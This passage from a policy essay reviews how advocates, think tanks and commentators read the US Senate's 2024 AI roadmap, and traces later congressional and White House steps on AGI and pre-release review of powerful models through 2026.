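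The eighth forum's influence is clearest in its own summary in the appendix, where the senators recorded that several participants shared Haven's view that work on short-term problems would provide "better standing and infrastructure to address long-term issues". They also recorded agreement on the need for "standard baselines for risk assessment", which resembles what Titus had said was missing and what Young had asked for outside the forum. The forum may have persuaded the senators that experts were too divided on catastrophe to support a law, and that only research would meet no opposition. That would explain the roadmap well, but so would the difficulty of getting two Democrats and two Republicans to sign the same document.

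### Two readings of the same text

People who feared a catastrophe disagreed about whether the roadmap was good news. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a guest at the second forum, was pleased that it recognised the risks from AGI but wanted much faster action. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) called for regulation to keep AI safe and reliable. A month later his institute said that regulation should include licences, independent audits and a requirement that developers prove a system is fit for release. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The institute feared that leaving the details to committees would waste time, especially with an election due in November.

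The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for laws against catastrophic risks, was harsher. It had already published a model bill for a federal office that would collect information on dangerous capabilities. "The roadmap has no destination," its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said in the center's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024). He complained that the Senate's leaders had not drafted any legislation after a year of listening.

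Mowshowitz also noticed that the words were missing and that the senators never mentioned losing control of AI. But he found it "hard not to consider this a win", because the senators asked committees to examine nearly all the policies he thought important: tests before release, export controls on models, controls built into chips, and a study of AGI. He guessed that the senators disagreed about existential risk and so justified these policies on ordinary grounds such as national security. He thought those grounds were good enough. He admitted he had little experience reading such documents.

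Most opponents of heavy regulation welcomed what had disappointed Green-Lowe. In *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer's AI Roadmap* (2024), Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance praised the senators for avoiding "apocalyptic" arguments. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* welcomed the lack of a broad new agency, compulsory licences or compulsory audits. The economist Tyler Cowen, another guest at the second forum, went furthest. In a column he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), he cited the roadmap as evidence that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement. He thought Washington was now more interested in accelerating AI than in hindering it.

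Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, disagreed with his own side. He told Miller and Hendrix that several provisions were "tuned to grapple with overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". He objected in particular to new export controls on AI and to treating models like nuclear secrets.

Mittelsteadt and Mowshowitz wanted opposite policies but found the same ideas in the text, which is good evidence that the ideas are there. Londoño was right about the tone. Cowen was right about the spending and the emphasis on staying ahead of China, but his forecast has not held up well, since three states have passed laws on frontier models. Green-Lowe's complaint is the hardest to answer, because a list of questions does not bind anyone. According to Frazier, Schumer replied that he had never intended the roadmap to produce legislation directly. He expected committees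 to use it to write bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of 2024.

Haven, a guest at the December forum, called the roadmap "a warmed-over white paper" of things to "consider" or "explore". Omaar, another guest, praised its emphasis on innovation and did not mention AGI. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute and work mainly on corporate power and present harms, called the nine forums "a stalling tactic". They wanted companies to show that their products were safe before releasing them. Bengio and Russell had asked for the same thing because they feared extinction, a fear Kak and West did not share. This safety requirement was the most important proposal missing from the roadmap.

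### Congress and AGI since 2024

Congress has taken up part of the question about AGI, mainly by delegating it. At the end of 2024, a bipartisan House task force produced a 273-page report with 85 recommendations, which Lawfare discussed with Adam Thierer, one of the Senate roadmap's early reviewers. The annual defence bill that became law in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including AGI. This makes a specific body responsible for the subject, which the roadmap did not do, but the committee's task is to advise the armed forces rather than decide what the law should require of private developers. The White House has since shown interest in another of the roadmap's questions. In May 2026 the Trump administration was discussing government review of powerful models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer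 moment*. An executive order could introduce such a review without Congress, but it could be revoked as easily as Biden's was.
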